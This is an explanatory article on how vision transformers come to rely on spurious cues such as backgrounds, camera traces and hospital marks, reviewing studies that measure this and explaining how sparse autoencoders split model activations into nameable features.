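# Sparse autoencoders and spurious cues in vision transformers

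## What are vision transformers, spurious cues and concepts?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Like other image classifiers, it can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a model that labels a bird "duck" because there is water behind it will do well on most photographs of ducks but badly on a duck in a car park. The water is a spurious cue, which means it goes with the label in the training images but isn't part of what defines a duck. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained on a ViT's internal numbers to split those numbers into parts that a person may be able to name, such as "water" or "feathers". Researchers hope to use these parts to find spurious cues inside the model and switch them off.

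Much of this research uses the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs in CUB, which are labelled by species, and pasting them onto scenery from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, whatever the background.

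Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists their sizes as follows (the percentages are calculated from the counts).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
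| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |

Imagine a classifier that ignores the bird and answers from the background alone. On the training images it is right 4,555 times out of 4,795, which is 95%, and it gets every single waterbird on land wrong. Average accuracy hides this completely. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \Pr\big(\text{prediction} = \text{label} \mid \text{image in group } g\big)$$

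The imaginary classifier scores zero on this measure, and real ones fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network from the generation before ViTs, in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. They had balanced the backgrounds in the test set to get enough examples of the rare pairings, so they weighted the average by each group's share of the training set. ViTs also show a gap, but its size depends heavily on how they were trained.

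The measure requires somebody to know the cue in advance. Sagawa and colleagues defined the four groups using prior knowledge that backgrounds mislead classifiers. A model could score well on all four and still rely on a third property that nobody annotated. Scores are also hard to compare between papers. Chakraborty and colleagues report 76.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same dataset, compared with the 60.0% above, after training with different settings, so an improvement is meaningful only relative to a baseline from the same experiment.

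Backgrounds are the most convenient spurious cues to study, but there are others. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that Sagawa and colleagues also used, the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and a ResNet-50 with 94.8% average accuracy was 41.1% accurate on its worst group.

### When is a cue spurious?

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) treats an image as the product of two sets of properties. One set is essential to the class, such as feather colour and webbed feet, and the other belongs to the environment and merely correlates with the class, such as a water scene. This distinction is a useful starting point, but it is less settled than it looks, because the environment can be real evidence of the class. Water behind a bird makes it more likely that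 the bird is a duck, and a birdwatcher who can see only a blurred, distant shape should take the water into account.

The counts in the table show how much evidence the background provides about the type of bird. In the training set, 23% of all birds are waterbirds, but the share is 85% on water backgrounds and under 2% on land. A model that will only be used on images in these proportions therefore benefits from using the background, particularly when the bird is hard to make out. In the test set, 22% of birds are waterbirds on either background, so the background provides no evidence and a model that still relies on it will make avoidable mistakes.

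Only the mix of images differs between the two sets, so whether water is a spurious cue depends on where someone intends to use the model. A spurious cue is an image property that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class, so relying on it fails on images where the property and the label no longer match. A fixed camera over one lake may never produce such an image, but an app that people point at birds anywhere will produce them daily. Sagawa and colleagues' training method minimises the worst loss over a set of possible test distributions, which the designer picks to cover the conditions under which the model should perform well.

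A model needs to represent water to recognise a lake, so representing water is not itself a flaw. The problem is that this representation influences the answer "waterbird". Much of the difficulty in later work comes from trying to measure or remove that influence without changing the rest of what the model does.

### One picture through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT in several sizes. The most relevant here is ViT-B/16, where "B" stands for "Base" and 16 is the side length of a patch in pixels.

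The network divides the 224 by 224 pixel picture into patches of 16 by 16, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. (A ViT-B/32, with patches twice as wide, has only 49.) Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and the network multiplies these by a learned matrix to get the patch token, a vector that also has 768 numbers, though only by coincidence at this patch size. The network then puts one extra vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out the same for every picture and later gathers information about the whole image. Finally, the network adds a learned vector to each token to encode its position, because nothing else in the sequence records which patches were next to each other.

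The resulting 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, and each layer does two things:

$$z' = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

Here $z$ is the whole set of token vectors, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales the numbers to keep them in a manageable range. Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. ViT-B runs 12 of these operations, called heads, side by side in each layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a non-linear function and shrinking the result back to 768.

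The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" at the end of the two formulas mean that a layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the numbers that the model computes for a given picture at a given layer its activations. For one picture, the residual stream at one layer consists of 197 × 768 numbers, roughly 151,000.

After the last layer, a classifier head converts the CLS token's 768 numbers into one score per class. Waterbirds has two classes, and the one with the higher score is the prediction. Image patches affect the prediction only through attention, which isn't built to favor patches that show a bird. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads gather information from most of the image even in the lowest layers. A patch of lake can therefore feed into the CLS token as easily as a patch of wing, and how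 much each contributes depends on training.

Papers in this literature often study models trained in one of three ways. Supervised training adjusts a ViT's weights until the head's scores match the pictures' class labels. CLIP trains an image model and a text model together on captioned pictures, so that the vectors of a matching picture and caption end up close together and those of mismatched pairs end up far apart. DINO uses neither labels nor captions. It trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, and a slowly updated copy of the network supplies the targets.

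DINO has no classifier head, and CLIP can compare a picture with a written class name but has no trained head for a particular set of classes. To classify with either, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the model, record its output vector for every training picture and fit a linear classifier to those vectors. If a probe can tell water scenes from land scenes, the activations contain that information, but a bird classifier built on the same activations may not use it. A probe trained on the lopsided Waterbirds images can itself learn to rely on the background, even if the ViT was never trained on that dataset.

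### What does a heat map leave out?

The older way to inspect an image classifier is to lay a heat map over the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the variant that Chakraborty and colleagues use, distributes the output score backward through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel has a share. Other methods use gradients or attention weights, and all of them show which locations in the image contributed to the output.

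Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, object that such methods show where a model focuses but not how it works internally. *Inside the Visual Mind*, which presents a toolbox for analysing ViTs with sparse autoencoders, similarly contrasts highlighting pixels with tracing concepts. Suppose, for example, that the map for a picture of a mallard highlights the lower breast. The model may have responded to the colour of the feathers, their texture, the curve of the body or the line where the bird meets the water, which would be a spurious cue. All four are in the same place, so the map cannot show which one the model used.

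In practice, a person has to name what the highlighted patches show. Ghosal and colleagues marked the patches that receive the most attention in a ViT trained on Waterbirds and described them as essential cues such as claw, beak and fur colour. "Claw" and "beak" are reasonable readings, but the attention weights don't show whether the model is responding to a beak's shape or its colour. Attention maps are also less reliable in the higher layers, where each patch token has already taken in information from other tokens. A strong weight on the token at the beak need not mean that the information started there.

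Heat maps can still help with this problem. Chakraborty and colleagues clustered the heat maps of a trained ResNet-50, used the clusters as proxies for the unknown groups and retrained the last layer on a balanced sample. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 76.8% to 92.5% without any group labels. Waterbirds suits the method because bird and background occupy different pixels, but worst-group accuracy also rose from 41.1% to 84.4% on CelebA, where the cue and the hair are much harder to separate by position. The maps therefore contain information about which strategy a model is using, but not a description of it, so someone who wants to know what the images in a cluster have in common still has to look at them and guess.

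### Neurons, directions and concepts

The information that a heat map lacks should be in the activations. The obvious place to start is a single neuron, meaning one of the 768 numbers in a token's vector or one of the 3,072 inside an MLP. One could collect the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they share, but often they share nothing. The same neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that whole attention heads are often polysemantic too.

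The usual explanation is superposition. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) describes it as the principle that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if "webbed foot" is the direction (1, 0), "bamboo" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "open water" is (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows at equal angles around a circle. The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. But if a patch contains only one concept, the values of the two neurons together identify it. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the result is the same as for an empty patch. The scheme therefore works when few concepts occur together. It works better in higher dimensions, because a space with 768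 dimensions has room for far more than 768 directions that are almost at right angles and so hardly interfere.

From here it is a short step to the idea that underlies most work with sparse autoencoders, the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Chiaburu and colleagues adopt, it holds that an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of directions,

$$x \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\, d_k$$

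where the number of directions $m$ is much larger than the length of $x$, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, only a few of the weights $z_k$ differ from zero for a given input, and each direction matches a concept that a person can understand. If this is true, then reading a model comes down to finding the directions.

It is a hypothesis. One can check with arithmetic whether a set of directions is large, nearly perpendicular and sparsely used, but the last clause, that each direction means something to a person, is a separate question. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that the structural conditions may be necessary for the hypothesis to hold but are not sufficient. They also cite work that casts doubt on the hypothesis. Some concepts may need a subspace of several dimensions (hue, which is circular, is a plausible candidate), and others may interact instead of adding up.

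This is why the word "concept" needs a stricter use than it often gets. Chiaburu and colleagues, like others, say they use "concepts", "neurons" and "SAE features" interchangeably. Here a concept is a visual property that a person can recognise and name, such as a colour, texture, part, object or scene. A direction in activation space is instead part of the model. When we call a direction "water", we claim that it matches the human concept, and we may be wrong if, for example, it responds to anything flat and blue.

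## Why do vision transformers rely on spurious cues, and how strongly?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The loss doesn't depend on how the model arrived at those predictions. If water helps to predict "waterbird" in the training images, then responding to water lowers the loss, just as responding to webbed feet does, even though the water is part of the background rather than the bird.

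This explains why a model can learn a spurious cue, but not why it would rely on the cue when the bird itself is more informative. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which networks relied more on a simple cue than on a more informative one that was harder to learn. Water is probably a simple cue, since a single patch can show it, whereas recognising a bill means combining several patches.

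### A worked example

Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, as in Waterbirds, and a very small model computes a score from two inputs:

$$\text{score} = w_b\, b + w_s\, s$$

The background $b$ is +1 for water and −1 for land. The bird's shape $s$ is +0.2 for a waterbird and −0.2 for a landbird, so it always indicates the correct label, but only weakly. A positive score means "waterbird", and a logistic function turns the score into a probability. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially gives each label a probability of 0.5.

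At each training step, every image pushes a weight toward the correct answer, in proportion to the size of the input and to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Averaged over all images, the first pushes are:

$$\text{background: } 0.5 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.45 \qquad \text{shape: } 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$$

The background weight therefore grows 4.5 times as fast. If we ignore the small contribution from shape, this weight stops growing at about 2.9, where the model assigns 95% probability to the label associated with the background. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. The model now behaves like the imaginary classifier that uses only the background, so it is wrong on every exception. On a test set with balanced backgrounds, it would be right half the time.

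The push on the shape weight is now

$$0.2 \times (0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95) = 0.019$$

which is about a fifth of what it was at the start. The model already gets most images nearly right, so they contribute little to further training, and half of the remaining push comes from the 5% of images that break the pattern. If only 1% of the images broke it, the push would have fallen to 0.004. Meanwhile, a waterbird on land has a score of $0.2\,w_s - w_b$, so the model keeps getting it wrong until the shape weight is five times the background weight.

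With enough training, this toy model learns to rely on shape because no other solution fits every image. A real network can instead memorise the few exceptions. Ghosal and colleagues found results consistent with this when they fine-tuned (further trained) six pretrained models on Waterbirds. Five of the six reached 100% accuracy on every group of training images, but their worst-group accuracy on test images was between 75% and 89%. The exceptions also took longer to learn. For a small ViT, the average training loss was close to zero after 20 passes through the data, while the loss on the exceptions took 40 passes to level off.

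In a ViT, the background reaches the prediction through attention. If a duck covers 40 of the 196 patches and the CLS token initially attends to all patches about equally, the background supplies about 80% of what the token takes in from the image. Training changes the queries and keys to give more weight to patches that help lower the loss, and on Waterbirds the water patches help from the first training step.

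### Does a stronger correlation lead to more reliance?

If this account is right, a model should rely on a cue more when the cue goes with the label more often. Stojnić and colleagues tested this with a cue that people can hardly see, the traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image's pixels. Compression discards some detail, and the traces differ slightly between settings. They assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs. They then compressed some images with their class's setting and the rest with a random setting, varying the proportion across versions of the dataset, and trained networks from scratch on each version.

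As the correlation between compression and class grew, accuracy fell on ordinary test images and rose on test images with the same class-specific compression, because the models had learned to use compression as a sign of the class. They also became better at encoding traces that the experiment had not tied to the classes, such as resizing and the make of the camera. The main experiments used a ResNet-50, but ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 showed the same pattern. The experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a comparison of existing models, because the researchers controlled the strength of the correlation.

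The effect is much smaller under natural conditions. To measure it, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. In one version, the labelled images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, those of the wrong classes did. The two versions differed in accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k.

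Models trained on captions show the same dependence. The researchers found about 40 million captioned web images that still carried information about the camera. They drew three sets of 6.4 million from these, with weak, natural and strong correlations between camera settings and topics. Football pictures, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Camera traces interfered more with recognition in CLIP-style models trained on the set with strong correlations.

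DINO models are less sensitive to these traces, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to training without labels or captions. The models are still somewhat sensitive, because camera traces also help to match two crops of the same picture. The way DINOv2 alters its training images may explain part of the difference. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 with the same colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion, the 2.7-point effect shrank to 1.4, and ordinary accuracy fell by about one point.

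### Are ViTs more robust than convolutional networks?

In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues studied this question by comparing ViTs with Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks based on ResNet. ViTs might do worse because they can connect any two parts of a picture, while convolutional networks have a built-in preference for local patterns. The researchers used models pretrained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of 12.8 million images. The transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k are called DeiT. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.

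| Pretraining | Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.1 | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 21.8 | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x3 | Convolutional | 211 | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x1 | Convolutional | 23.5 | 92.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.1 | 85.9% | 44.6% |
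| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-S/16 | Transformer | 21.8 | 84.5% | 46.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x3 | Convolutional | 211 | 87.0% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x1 | Convolutional | 23.5 | 86.3% | 63.5% |

The transformers did better than convolutional networks of similar or greater size after pretraining on the larger dataset, but they did much worse after pretraining on the smaller one. Developers also varied the training images differently for the two groups of transformers, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap between 89.3% and 44.6%.

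The researchers also pasted each of 11,788 birds onto both a water and a land background. ViT-B/16 gave the same answer on both backgrounds for 93.9% of the birds, compared with 92.9% for the largest BiT model. This gap was much smaller than the gap in worst-group accuracy. As the researchers removed images of waterbirds on land from the training set, both types of model got worse, but the convolutional network declined faster and was close to guessing once 90% of these images were gone. They concluded that the pretrained ViTs generalise better from the few images that break the usual match between bird and background, but that ViTs also fail when such images are scarce.

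They attributed much of this robustness to attention. When they allowed each patch to attend only to patches within a certain distance, worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the distance shrank, and at the tightest limit the model misclassified every image in the smallest group. However, they imposed the limit only at test time, so some of the drop may come from running the model in a way it wasn't trained for. The DeiT models also have unrestricted attention, yet they had the lowest worst-group accuracy. Attention across the whole image may help a well-pretrained model, but it doesn't protect a model by itself.

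### Known cues in ImageNet

Waterbirds has a single cue that researchers put there on purpose. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for cues that got into ImageNet by accident. They took a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input and, for each class, calculated the main directions in which the last-layer activations varied between training images. For each of ten directions per class, a researcher looked at the five training images that scored highest on it, heat maps, and an image generated to score as high as possible. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

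Spurious cues for ImageNet classes include graffiti for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and water jets for fireboats. Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful if it triggers the class without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of empty feeders "hummingbird", and did the same for pictures of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is one of the classes. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal this, because hummingbird feeders appear only in hummingbird pictures in ImageNet's training set.

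The comparison between models uses 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. For hummingbirds, for example, the AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher "hummingbird" score to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of the cue alone. A model that ignores the cue should have an AUC close to 1. The average AUCs over the 100 cues were as follows.

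| Training data | ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 0.803 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 | 0.931 |

The ViT's lead almost disappears with more pretraining and reverses in the last row. Even the lead in the first row may be overstated, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four selected models mistook it for the class. All four were convolutional networks, so the test is biased towards photographs that fool such networks. The benefit of ImageNet-21k may come from its separate classes for feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which require a model to tell them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. But pretraining on much larger collections of web images brought no further improvement.

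They also checked that the directions they found affect predictions. Removing the positive contribution of these directions from the class scores raised the AUC of the original ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. When they transferred the correction to the ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k, its AUC rose by only 0.009.

After pretraining on a large dataset, ViTs can be more robust to a background cue than convolutional networks, but they still fail on some images. In that setting, the best ViT of Ghosal and colleagues misclassified about one in ten images in its worst group, compared with about one in thirty overall. Much of the remaining reliance on spurious cues seems to come from the data. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images that contain the usual cues for their class and images that lack them. The accuracy gap in each class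 was strongly correlated between models, with an average correlation of 0.69 for pairs of diverse models, so a class with a large gap in one architecture usually has a large gap in others.

Later work also weakens the idea that more pretraining data makes a model more robust in general. Stojnić and colleagues found that JPEG settings correlate with class more strongly in ImageNet-21k than in ImageNet-1k, and that models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, including ViTs, are more sensitive to camera traces. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k therefore reduces reliance on backgrounds and bird feeders but increases reliance on camera traces.

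### How much does CLIP depend on backgrounds?

Early results were mixed on whether learning from captions makes CLIP depend less on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) used Waterbirds to test a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested CLIP on telling spiders from crabs. For spiders on a beach, it was right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

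*From What to How* (2025) tested several CLIP ViTs on 50 of the ImageNet cues from Neuhaus and colleagues, and on cues it detected automatically. CLIP was more robust to these cues than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. CLIP did much worse when a picture contained misleading text or a class name had two meanings, such as "crane". Training on captions thus seems to reduce reliance on some spurious cues but introduce other problems. Adding a trained classifier can undo the improvement. *Spuriosity Rankings* found that CLIP lost much of its robustness when a linear head was fitted on ImageNet.

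These studies mostly infer reliance on the background from a drop in accuracy, which can be misleading. CounterAnimal, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes it, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common and uncommon surroundings, and CLIP does significantly worse when the surroundings are uncommon. To investigate the errors, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, grouped similar patches, blocked attention to one group at a time and measured how far the match between image and class name fell. If the groups that mattered most lay outside the animal, they attributed the error to the background. This applied to only 6.7% of errors on CounterAnimal and 9.1% on ImageNet. On CounterAnimal, 60.4% of errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

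Yet the same paper reports a large effect of changing the background. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 percentage points on average. It hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others.

These results need not conflict. Suppose CLIP classifies a jaguar in a living room as a "cheetah". The decisive patches are on the animal, so the method doesn't count a background error, but in a forest the trees might have changed the answer to "jaguar". A model can therefore depend on a background without the heat map showing it when that background is missing. The editing model may also have altered the animals slightly, in which case some of the 23.8 points are not due to the background.

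### Removing one patch at a time

Another way to measure reliance on a cue is to corrupt the part of the image that contains it and measure the drop in accuracy. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to regions that showed spurious cues. In its examples of background cues, CLIP's ViT-B/32 lost between 26 and 75 percentage points of accuracy. But noise is itself unusual, so a model may react to it instead of the missing cue.

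ViTs offer a cleaner way to do this, because they can process a sequence with a token missing. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed each of the 196 patch tokens in turn from each image in the ImageNet validation set and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the largest drop from a patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop from a patch inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch was outside the box.

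The three ViT-B/16 models compared were a model with ordinary supervised training, a DINO model and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. The architecture was the same, so the training method evidently makes a large difference to which parts of an image a ViT uses. On images that at least one model got wrong, the ratios were higher and closer together, at 0.94, 0.84 and 0.83.

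The method also revealed watermarks, some of which influenced the prediction more than the object did. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest ratios for all three models were "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". These objects often cover only one patch, so it may be sensible to use the keyboard or the ice rink to recognise them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that influence from outside the box is only a proxy for a spurious cue, and that nobody has checked their scores against known cases.

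Removing one patch at a time probably also underestimates the influence of large backgrounds. If 100 patches show a lake, removing one leaves 99 with much the same information, and the prediction may hardly change. A watermark that fits into one or two patches is much easier to detect. A small object also leaves more patches outside the box than inside, so the largest drop is more likely to come from outside by chance. Both problems affect comparisons between images more than comparisons between models on the same images, so the result for DINO is the most trustworthy of these findings.

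The researchers then fine-tuned three ViTs to classify breast masses in mammograms from the VinDr-Mammo dataset. The influential patches were in the breast tissue in some images and outside the breast in others, for example in the fat of the chest. The researchers show individual cases but don't report how common such cases are. The study therefore demonstrates that the method can flag suspicious predictions in medicine, but not that these classifiers generally depend on irrelevant tissue.

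### An attention head that responds to marks on X-rays

Hospitals often stamp letters or codes in the corner of a chest X-ray. If one hospital has sicker patients, a classifier can use that hospital's stamp to predict disease. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the parts of a ViT that respond to such marks. They ran 200 X-rays of COVID-19 patients through a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ordinary photographs and examined all 144 attention heads. On the first X-ray they examined, one head in the eighth layer put 34.6% of the CLS token's attention on a single corner patch containing text, while no other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch.

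In 123 of the 200 images, or 62%, the head attended more than twice as strongly to the top left corner as to the lungs. The researchers then painted over the corner with a texture matching its surroundings. In the affected images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, and in the others it stayed about the same. They found similar heads in DeiT-Base and in the larger ViT-L/16. Fine-tuning all layers on the X-rays made little difference, since 121 of the 123 affected images remained affected. Muhumuza and Kalenzi explain that the marks go together with disease in the training data, so the loss never penalises attention to them. That fits the mechanism described above, but 200 images may have been too few for fine-tuning to change the head.

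The most important test of reliance was switching the head off. In a version of the model fine-tuned for diagnosis, this changed the prediction for 4.9% of images with a mark and 5.2% of images without one. Switching off two more heads with narrowly focused attention raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Neither test gave any sign that the heads mattered more when a mark was present.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the information about the marks is spread over many components, so the model can do without these three heads. But their data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the classifier doesn't use the marks for its diagnosis. The head already attended to corners before the model was trained on any X-rays, which suggests that it responds to high contrast in general. Painting over the marks and checking whether the diagnoses change would help decide between the two explanations,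 but the researchers measured only attention when they painted over the marks.

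## How does a sparse autoencoder split activations into concepts?

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the directions that the linear representation hypothesis predicts. They run many images through a ViT, record the activations at one layer and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from as few directions as possible. They keep the ViT's weights fixed and supply no labels or list of concepts.

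### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

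- $x$ is the activation of one token, a vector of $d$ numbers (768 in ViT-B).
- $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned vector of the same length. Stevens and colleagues start it at the average activation, so the features describe how a token differs from a typical one.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $n$ rows, one per feature. Multiplying a row with the token gives a score for how well the two match.
- $b_{\text{enc}}$ raises or lowers each score, which determines how good a match the feature needs before it becomes active.
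- ReLU replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- $f$ is the resulting list of $n$ feature activations, most of them zero.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a matrix with $n$ columns. Each column is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary.
- $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, again $d$ numbers.

Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to lower the loss:

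$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n} |f_k|$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Stevens and colleagues train with the L1 penalty because the more natural penalty, a count of the active features, changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. They use the count only to compare finished SAEs.

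Without a sparsity penalty, an SAE with 1,536 features could rebuild every activation perfectly by giving each of the 768 neurons one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values. These features would be as hard to interpret as the neurons. Stevens and colleagues also rescale each feature's direction to length one after every training step. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving all feature activations and doubling the length of all directions, without becoming any sparser.

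### One token through the network

Take a patch from the picture of a mallard, at the line where the breast meets the water. Suppose the SAE has 6,144 features, eight for each of the 768 numbers, and about 35 of them are active on a typical token. (The sizes are only an example.)

The encoder subtracts $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the patch's 768 numbers and calculates 6,144 scores. After the ReLU, about 6,109 of them are zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each of the remaining 35 or so features by its activation, then adds the results and $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get 768 numbers close to the original ones. This gives a list of about 35 entries for what the token represents, such as "feature 812, strength 4.1" and "feature 5,077, strength 1.6", but someone still has to find out what each feature responds to.

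The earlier example with two neurons and three concepts shows how the decoder adds directions. "Webbed foot" was (1, 0), "bamboo" was (−0.5, 0.87) and "open water" was (−0.5, −0.87). If "webbed foot" is active with strength 2 and "open water" with strength 1, the decoder calculates

$$2 \times (1,\ 0) + 0 \times (-0.5,\ 0.87) + 1 \times (-0.5,\ -0.87) = (1.5,\ -0.87)$$

Strengths of 3, 1 and 2 would give the same result, because the three arrows cancel when they are equally strong. The reconstruction term is therefore the same for both answers. The L1 penalty is lower for the first answer, whose strengths add up to 3 rather than 6, so training favours the answer without bamboo. That is a sensible choice if images usually contain few concepts at once, but it would be wrong for a patch that shows all three.

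### What do the variants change?

The L1 penalty shrinks every activation and sets weak ones to zero. Suppose a single feature is active, its direction fits perfectly and its correct activation is $a$. The loss is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at $f = 0$ if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. It is also hard to predict how many features a given $\lambda$ will leave active. Stevens and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and three learning rates, and chose among them by judging the features by eye.

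Most variants replace the penalty with a rule for which scores to keep. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, so $k$ is the only setting to tune, but a patch of plain sky gets as many features as a patch of crowded market. BatchTopK only requires an average of $k$ features per token across a batch, so a complicated patch can use more features than a plain one. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta$ for each feature, keeps scores above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The following made-up scores for four features show the difference.

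| Rule | Complicated patch (2.0, 1.2, 0.9, −0.4) | Plain patch (0.7, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.8$ | 2.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A Gated SAE works a little like JumpReLU, but it uses one set of encoder weights to determine whether a feature is active and another to calculate how strongly it is active.

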